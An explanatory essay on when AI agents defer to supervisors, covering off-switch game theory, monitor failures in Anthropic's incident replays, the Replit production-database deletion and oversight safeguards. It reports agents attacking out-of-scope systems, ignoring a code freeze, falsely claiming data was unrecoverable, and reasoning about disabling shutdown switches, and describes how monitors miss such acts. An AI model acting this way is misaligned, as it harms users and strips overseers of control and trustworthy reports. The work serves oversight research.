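In simple mathematical games that researchers have studied, an agent that knows less than its supervisor leaves more decisions to the supervisor in some cases but not in others. Deferring more seems natural, as when a new employee who doesn't know a company's systems asks before deleting a file, while an experienced one often doesn't need to. If agents always behaved this way, missed events would do less damage, because the agents that had missed the most would also ask the most.

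### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that a person can switch off but that can also disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

- It can act immediately, which gives the person no chance to stop it.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.
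- It can switch itself off.

The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much she would value the action. Switching off has a value of zero.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is more than 10 because Alice refuses the bookings she would have disliked.

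In general, if U is the value of the action to the person, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of letting the person choose. The second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. In the hotel example it is 18 − 10 = 8. If the possible values run from −10 to 90 instead, Rob is more confident that Alice wants the hotel, and the advantage falls to 0.5. If Rob were certain, it would be zero.

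Waiting helps only because the person's decision carries information. A robot that expected someone to press the switch at random would gain nothing by waiting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent that treats its goal as settled. Such an agent regards human intervention as interference rather than information, so it has no reason of this kind to keep its off switch.

In this game, Rob is uncertain about what Alice wants, not about events in the environment. Alice knows her own preferences and everything relevant that Rob knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people and robots may have different information, and that a robot missing a key fact might choose something the person knows to be disastrous, but their game does not model this difference.

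### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the agent may each know something the other doesn't. Chance selects a state of the world, and each player receives a private observation. The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the person decides whether the action goes ahead. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. The researchers look for the pair of plans, one for each player, with the highest average payoff.

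In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

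| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, approving the code would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

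Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, while the person follows the same rule as before. The average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of plans does as well. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused because she can't tell it from code that would crash her computer. The agent knows that legacy code can do little harm, so it does better by not giving her the chance to refuse.

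The agent should still leave some decisions to the person. If it never waited, it could average at most 1/2, by running the legacy code. The person could also keep her control if the agent could tell her which code it had. The agent could then always wait, and she would approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

### Between knowing more and knowing less

The intuition that a less informed agent defers more is right when one side clearly knows more. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation adds nothing about the state to what the person has already observed, there is a best plan in which the agent always waits for the person to decide. If the person's observation adds nothing to the agent's, there is a best plan in which the agent never waits. The better informed side can make the decision in either case, even if it doesn't know the full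 state.

Few agents are in such a clear position. The coding agent in the opening example knew less than its colleague about the lockout rule but more about the repair it was going to save. When each side knows something the other doesn't, taking information away from the agent can make it defer less.

In one example, an agent can try to fix all the bugs in a person's code, but it may introduce new ones. The person is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and she can't see how many.

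| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the agent can see whether there are few, some or many bugs, it can avoid every loss. It should go ahead when there are many, since novice and expert programmers both benefit. Otherwise it should ask, and a novice will approve while an expert will refuse.

Suppose the agent can now tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. An expert still has to refuse when asked, because she would lose 4 from the fix if there were few bugs. But with more than a few bugs, the fix is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 to her on average. The agent therefore does better by going ahead without asking in that case, and it now asks only when there are few bugs.

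| What the agent can see | When it waits | Share of cases in which it waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, some or many bugs | Few or some bugs | 2/3 | 11/6 |
| Few, or more than a few | Few bugs | 1/3 | 10/6 |
| Nothing | Always | All | 9/6 |

The first two rows come from Garber and colleagues, and the third follows from the same payoffs. As the agent loses information, it first asks less often and then asks about everything, and the average payoff never rises.

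Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. Suppose there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and approving whenever she sees a 1 would lose on average. She therefore approves only on version 2.0, the agent should always wait for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, she can also approve on version 1.1. That works for type B code, but with type A code it allows the harmful case on version 1.1 and blocks the useful one on version 1.0. The agent should then run type A code without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

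A change in what the agent or the person knows affects which situations they can tell apart when deciding whether to run the code, so their best plan may then require the agent to ask more or less often. The person can also learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, a person who knows the agent's plan can infer from a request that the code is modern. But the reversals don't depend on this inference, because the best plans in these examples stay the same if the person doesn't make it.

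### When the agent can send only a few messages

Being able to send messages should help, and in these games it never lowers the best average payoff. If the agent can report its whole observation, it can always leave the decision to the person. More limited communication may not make this possible.

Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent has three possible observations. Suppose two of them have a probability of 1% each. Without messages, the agent should always wait. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which of these rare observations it has made and act without asking otherwise, so it waits only 2% of the time. With three, it can report every observation and go back to always waiting.

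As published, this example has a tie, because an agent with two messages can do equally well by always waiting and using one message for two of its observations. Slightly reducing two of the smaller losses breaks the tie in favour of asking less, so the general point still holds. Language-model agents can write any message, so the practical limit is more likely to be how much a person will read.

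### What the games assume

These examples prove that deference can fall when an agent knows less, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common. In their games, an agent that doesn't wait is doing what is best for the person, as measured by the payoff. However, they argue that a payoff rarely captures everything people care about, so an agent that bypasses a person to maximise it may still do something the person would object to.

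Asking also places no burden on Alice in these games. When the hotel could be worth −10 to 90, Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so if asking burdened Alice by more than that, it would be better to book without her.

The person also has to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Neth adds that an agent may mishear a sensible answer. In the same hotel example, if Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by not asking. Neth also argues that some agents might not value learning at all. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, for example, may avoid information because it could be misled.

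Each game lasts for one decision. In the original version, the person's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself.

The assumption that the agent and the person share a payoff matters most. If their goals differ, the agent can no longer infer from the person's refusal that the action is bad by its own standard. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

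The warning that a less informed agent may defer less is more robust than the reassuring results, which depend heavily on these assumptions. If an ideal agent can defer less when it knows less, even to an ideal person with the same goals, designers can't count on a real agent to ask people when it lacks information.

The games leave out another danger. The agent in them may be uncertain which state it is in, but both players know every state that could occur. Suppose the agent in the File Deletion Game has never heard of version 1.0. It expects modern code to earn 5 every time and legacy code to lose 1, so it runs all modern code and discards the rest. The true average payoff is 0. This agent knows less than the original one but never asks the person, because it doesn't realise that the person knows anything useful.

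A designer can instead make deference itself a goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five goals, in order of priority: to wait for the person, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and, last, to do its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify acting without permission, so the agent waits regardless of what the agent or the person knows. In the File Deletion Game, it would earn 1 instead of 7/4 if it couldn't send messages, but 2 if it could report the type of code. It would also wait if it had never heard of version 1.0, which is a good reason to prefer this approach when agents may be unaware of something important.

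The guarantee holds only if the agent learns the five goals accurately. Deference alone doesn't ensure a good outcome, since a person who approved everything in the File Deletion Game would earn only 1/2 on average.

### Hiding information from the person

An agent that waits for a person's decision can still influence it by changing what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that share a person's goals but have different information. In the paper, an action interferes with the person's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and leave the person better informed.

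In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some versions work with the rest of her system. The agent knows which ones, but in this game it can't tell her. Its best option is to hide the incompatible versions, so any version she picks will work. She loses information about what is available, but if she knows the agent's rule, she learns which versions are compatible.

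The agent has no need to hide anything if it can send messages without giving anything up and the person reliably understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect real communication to fall short of this. Hiding is also risky when the agent's information may be out of date. Suppose a colleague updates the system at noon so that another version now works, and the agent doesn't notice. The agent will keep hiding that version, and the person won't be able to tell from the list that there is a mistake to correct.

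An agent may also hide information because the person makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. With one choice of error rate, her choice is worth about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the agent should give her the summary, even though it leaves out how much better the setting is.

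A less informed agent can be safer in this respect. Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes. In their example, an agent installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation fails half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she shouldn't run it, so she gets 0. If the agent turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best agent turns logging on and reveals its own failures.

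### Learning nothing from an interruption

In the off-switch game, an agent should learn from a person's decision to stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proposed almost the opposite approach of preventing interruptions from affecting what an agent learns.

In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, a robot could also learn to disable its off switch.

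In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, an interruption temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, and the robot learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. This works with some learning methods but not others. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next, even if a person forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually comes next, so interruptions distort its estimates. A simple modification to Sarsa corrects this.

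The guarantee is only that the distortion disappears in the long run, as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. To allow this exploration, the off switch must sometimes fail early on and become fully reliable only over time, which few people would accept in a dangerous machine. The proof also doesn't cover a language-model agent that reads about an off switch in a file and reasons about what to do.

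An agent that learns nothing from interruptions will also repeat the behaviour that caused them. The robot will keep going out in the rain, and somebody will have to keep carrying it in. Orseau and Armstrong accept this because they assume that the designers have given the robot the right rewards. If the rewards are wrong, the interruption is valuable evidence of that. An agent of this kind would have had no incentive to resist when Marta revoked the key to stop the copying of medical notes, but it wouldn't have learned that the copying was a mistake.

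### Keeping the agent ignorant of its off switch

A simpler idea is to keep the agent unaware of its off switch. It can't plan to disable a switch it has never considered, and the switch can work without the agent knowing about it. This is probably part of why nobody worries about switching off a game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero, which has no information about the people who could switch it off.

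The main objection is that ignorance also removes the agent's reason to cooperate. In the off-switch game, the agent waits because it knows that a person might stop it and would have a good reason to. If it is unaware that anyone could stop it, it can only choose between acting and not acting. In the File Deletion Game, such an agent's average payoff would be at most 1/2, compared with 7/4 for an agent that sometimes waits.

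A designer could avoid this by teaching the agent to ask for approval but not telling it about an emergency switch. The agent would still have a reason to ask, but it might disable the switch by accident. For example, it might close a background program to free memory without knowing that the program carries out shutdown commands. Nayebi's goal of keeping the switch working wouldn't help, because the agent can't protect the switch without some estimate of whether it works.

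An off switch may also be hard to keep secret. Language models are trained on a lot of text about off switches, so a capable agent could guess that its developers had installed one. If it were trying to avoid being stopped, it might then look for every kind of switch they could have used. Secrecy is a reasonable protection when a program can only play games, but when an agent can search and change the computer it runs on, it is safer to put the switch out of its reach and tell it that the switch exists.

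## Supervising an agent that does not know what it has missed

An agent can ask about or report only what it has noticed. In the opening example, the agent didn't know the lockout rule existed, so it asked nothing about it and reported that login worked again. A supervisor who relies on the agent's questions and reports won't learn about the rule either.

### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, and in 20 of them someone changes something relevant without announcing it. The agent notices 14 of the changes and asks a person what to do. It misses the other six, makes an error in each of those tasks and reports success.

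The supervisor receives 14 sensible questions. She would receive the same 14 if there had been only 14 changes and the agent had caught them all, so she can't infer from the questions how many errors remain. The number of remaining errors depends on who or what else checks the work.

| What the supervisor adds | Silent errors left each day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| A monitor that relies on the agent's account | Up to 6 |
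| An independent check that catches 80% of errors | 1.2 |
| Two such checks that miss errors independently of each other | 0.24 |
| Two such checks that miss the same errors | 1.2 |

An independent check takes its information from the environment instead of from the agent. For auth.ts, a program could compare the file just before and after the save, and list any deleted lines that the agent had never read. A check that catches 80% of the 6 errors a day leaves 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

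To estimate how many errors remain, the supervisor could audit a random sample of the 986 tasks that the agent finished without asking. But silent errors are rare, so she can learn little from a small sample. If she audits 50 tasks a day and always recognises an error, she will find none on about 73% of days. Over 20 working days, she should find about six errors.

She could also plant changes in copies of real tasks and count how many the agent notices. If it notices 35 out of 50, or 70%, and asks about 14 real changes, she can estimate that there were about 14/0.7 = 20 real changes in total. This estimate is too low if the planted changes are easier to notice than the real ones.

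### Monitors that share the agent's mistake

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. An offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in one incident, so it would probably have missed the attack. The monitor had read the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and it treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

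Removing the chain of thought does not always work. The same monitor would have flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the chain of thought, and examine anything it flags either time. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms. Anthropic does not report trying it.

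Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Anthropic says they look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When they detect either, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. The monitors may work partly because a machine's internet access doesn't depend on what the model believes. But Anthropic built them in response to the incidents and gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms, so it is unclear how well they would handle a different kind of mistake.

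The classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode, which reviews actions before they run, had mixed results. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action. If each action had the same chance of a block, this would happen after about 7 actions on average for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. The research model's entire run had about 1,330 actions, so the user might never have heard about the attack. (Blocks probably come in clusters, which would alert the user sooner.)

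Anthropic suggests that the 7% was so low because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. A monitor can therefore get a mistaken assumption from its own instructions as well as from the agent's reasoning.

A monitor that flags everything is not much use either. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would also block a legitimate exercise, so Anthropic does not use them in security tests.

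### The Replit database deletion

An agent's report about its own mistake can also be wrong. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from written descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then wrongly told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work in this case.

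The rollback did work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says the agent called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said rollback covered database changes. But that passage is about the development environment, where people build and test software, and the lost data came from the production database, which the live application used. Someone who read the documentation might still have been unsure whether a rollback would work, and the best way to find out was to try it.

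Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known how to recover the data. The published evidence doesn't settle this. Most of the details come from his own posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but its explanation of the deletion deserves as much caution as its claim about recovery.

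A false report of this kind can make a temporary loss permanent, because a user who believes the data are gone may start rebuilding the database and overwrite the copy that could have restored it. A supervisor should therefore check the backup system directly to find out what can be recovered, ideally by practising a restoration before anything goes wrong.

Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent following an instruction. On 20 July, he wrote that tools like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and reported that the agent had broken another one seconds later. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. An agent with no access to the production database can't delete the data there, even if it forgets an instruction or has a false belief about backups.

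### Reminders, permission and a way out

Anthropic's replays of the incidents give some evidence about what makes an agent stop. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, the researchers inserted a user message shortly before a harmful action. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any others.

When this reminder was the last thing in the context window, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when the reminder was followed by one more turn of the model's own activity, and in 40% when it was followed by three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The percentages are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 replays, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

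Anthropic concludes that a few turns of continued activity can override the reminder. But the later turns in these replays apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder. The edited transcript would therefore have shown the model ignoring the reminder several times, which may have encouraged it to do so again. A model that received the reminder during a real run would usually have stopped immediately. Even so, a harness should probably repeat the scope just before each risky action, because an agent may work for hours after reading its original instructions.

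Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's system with each kind of information Anthropic added.

| Added information | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
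| A banner on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the information about permission made much difference. The percentages match whole numbers out of 48, so each row probably comes from 48 replays. If so, the note's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

An operator can forbid access to a particular company only if she knows the agent might attack it, and nobody knew this during the incident. A rule that permits only the systems on a list avoids this problem because it also blocks systems that nobody has thought of.

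Anthropic now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody accidentally leaves a connection open, as happened in the incidents, the instruction still applies even though the claim would be false.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. In the replay, Anthropic let the research model end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and the model gave a valid justification. The model always took this exit soon after discovering that its target was gone. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. This may be because it had already formed a theory that allowed it to continue.

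An exit has to work, unlike the one that the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use. Even a working exit helps only when the agent knows that something is wrong, so the agent that overwrote the lockout rule would have had no reason to use one.

Developers can also train models to accept that a task is impossible, but this may make the models less convenient to use. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other trained without these tasks and was penalised for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. It does not report the separate effect of penalising questions, but such a penalty could discourage an agent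 from asking the 14 questions in the earlier example.

### What the supervisor can miss

A supervisor also needs situation awareness. Human-factors researchers have long known that people who only watch an automated system tend to lose track of what it is doing. They have fewer reasons to look closely, and when the system fails, they need time to work out its state before they can take over. If an agent acts every five seconds and its supervisor needs two minutes to catch up, the agent will have taken 24 more actions by the time she understands the problem.

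Supervision can get harder as an agent becomes more reliable. Suppose a supervisor reviews 40 of the 1,000 tasks an agent completes each day. If the agent makes six silent errors a day, she would come across one about every four working days. If it improved to one silent error in 10,000 tasks, she would come across one about every 250 working days, and might have stopped looking carefully long before then.

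Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar argument about complacency in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's test. The scientists discovered the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

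In this case, the scientists independently checked the agent's answer against a known correct one, but this tested only the result. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer. A supervisor who needs to trust the agent on new data has to check its method too.

The laboratory also watches for an error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves video data between the two can shift every label by one frame without causing an error message, and the resulting graph still looks plausible. The laboratory's lead researcher uses a quick test. Flies alternate their left and right legs when they walk, so the two lines on a graph of leg positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This test can reveal a mix-up that the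 agent hasn't noticed, but it might not detect a shift of one frame.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A company running 1,000 such tasks a day would need more than 60 full-time readers.

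Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor can step in effectively only if she understands the agent, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They warn that users in this position can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The examples from the laboratory are persuasive, but they involve reviews after the agents had finished, so they don't show how often people miss errors while watching an agent live.

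### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect anomalies. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (excerpt reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In addition, they should be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state (activeMind.legal).

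These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that repairs a company's login page would usually fall outside the category.

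Under the article, a person needs more than a stop button, which is also the main argument of Passi and Singh. But the abilities it lists mostly concern the system and its output. If an agent overwrites a colleague's rule and every test passes, someone who monitors only the agent may see no anomaly. To notice the loss, they would need information about the file from another source, which the list doesn't explicitly mention. A developer could still provide that information to make oversight effective.

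Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, either. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. DLA Piper, another law firm, advises companies to record and analyse when people override a system. These records help companies find recurring faults, but like the agent's 14 questions, they cover only problems that somebody noticed.

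### Comparing safeguards

Each common safeguard addresses a different gap in what the agent or the supervisor knows, or in what the supervisor can do about it.

| Safeguard | Gap it helps to close | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of the environment | The agent did not observe an event | The check does not look for that kind of event |
| Explicit scope | The agent does not know what it is allowed to do | The agent forgets or disregards the scope, unless software enforces it |
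| Confirmation before an irreversible action | The agent lacks information that a person has | The person knows no more than the agent |
| Heartbeat signal | Nobody knows that a program or connection has failed | The program is running but mistaken |
| Safe default when contact is lost | The agent cannot receive corrections | The default is wrong for the situation |
| Working way to stop | The agent carries on after someone has noticed a problem | Nobody notices the problem |

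The independent check helps most with silent errors, because it can find a change that neither the agent nor the supervisor knows about. The version checks described earlier are a strong form of independent check because they can also prevent the error. But someone has to decide what to check. A program that compares two versions of auth.ts would find the missing lockout rule, but it would not find a new company policy that makes a correct file unacceptable.

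A confirmation request can do almost as much if it contains the right information. The manager in the opening example would have had good reason to refuse a request that read "This save will delete six lines that a colleague added at 10:04," but none to refuse "Save auth.ts?" The harness has to produce the more detailed message by comparing the files, because the agent can't describe lines it has never read. It has to compare them again after the manager approves, in case something changed while the agent was waiting.

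People can't approve every action. Suppose each of the 1,000 daily tasks takes 20 actions, and a person needs five seconds to approve one. Approving them all would take about 28 hours a day. If only 100 tasks include an irreversible action, and people approve only those actions, spending a full minute on each takes less than two hours. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, messages to other people and the deletion or overwriting of data as examples of irreversible actions. Whether some of these are irreversible can depend on the circumstances. For example, deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup and somebody has checked that it works.

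A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Heartbeats are useful for monitors as well as agents. If a program that reports file changes has reported nothing for eight hours, there may have been no changes, or the program may have crashed. If it has kept sending heartbeats, a crash is a much less likely explanation, though the program could still be watching the wrong files.

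A shorter interval between heartbeats stops a disconnected agent sooner, but it also makes brief network faults stop the agent more often. If a supervisor's computer sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the harness stops the agent after three are missing, the agent can continue for about 30 seconds after the connection fails. At two emails a second, it could delete 60 in that time.

When an agent loses contact with its supervisor, stopping is usually a sensible default, but it shouldn't stop halfway through moving money between two accounts. The Cruise car's default of pulling over after a side impact shows how a reasonable rule can go wrong. For software agents, the supervisor can issue passwords or keys that expire after a few minutes unless the supervisor's system renews them. The agent then loses access even if it hasn't noticed the loss of contact.

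Stopping an agent should not depend on the model reading a message. Summer Yue had to go to the computer and end the processes herself. A company should test its stop command under realistic conditions, such as during a long deletion, and check that the command also stops any helper agents and queued actions.

Anthropic says that the tests that led to the incidents relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to also state the scope explicitly, monitor runs live and check before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended outside connection. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. These measures are more useful together because they rely on different information. For example, a tester who wrongly believes that a connection is closed may write a misleading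 prompt, but a monitor that detects internet traffic can still end the run.

### The costs of supervision

An independent check also produces false alarms. In the earlier example, it examines the 986 tasks that the agent finished without asking, and 980 of these contain no silent error. If it raises a false alarm for 2% of those 980, the supervisor receives about 20 false alarms a day and about five real ones. About four in five alarms are false, so she may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. If she wrongly dismisses half of the real ones, the silent errors left each day rise from 1.2 to 3.6.

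Something similar happened at Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating or don't work properly. By spring 2026, developers were producing tasks faster than reviewers could examine them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A large backlog makes careful review harder, though the company does not say that fatigue caused these mistakes.

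Supervision also slows the work. If a person takes 20 minutes to answer each of the agent's 14 questions, the tasks involved wait for more than four and a half hours in total while the agent's information gets older. Partnership on AI adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

When errors cost little and are easy to reverse, it can be reasonable to leave the agent unsupervised. Suppose reviewing the check's 25 alarms a day takes about two hours, at five minutes each, and costs the company $100. The check prevents 4.8 errors a day, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $21 to fix. A badly formatted heading costs much less than that, but a lost security rule could cost far more.

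But an error does little harm only if somebody can find it before it causes further trouble. Six wrong labels a day may not matter, but after a year there will be 2,190 of them, and other people may have relied on them. An agent may also repeat the same mistake in every task, so the harm from a typical error is a poor guide to the harm from a bad day. And if the company keeps backups for only 30 days, it can no longer reverse an error that nobody finds for two months.

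A company can often limit the damage from an agent's errors by changing where the agent works. For example, an agent could reformat copies of 1,000 documents overnight, with nobody watching and no access to the originals. In the morning, a person could inspect a sample, and a program could check whether anyone had edited the originals since the copies were made. The company would replace only the unchanged originals and keep the old versions until it was confident that the new ones were correct.
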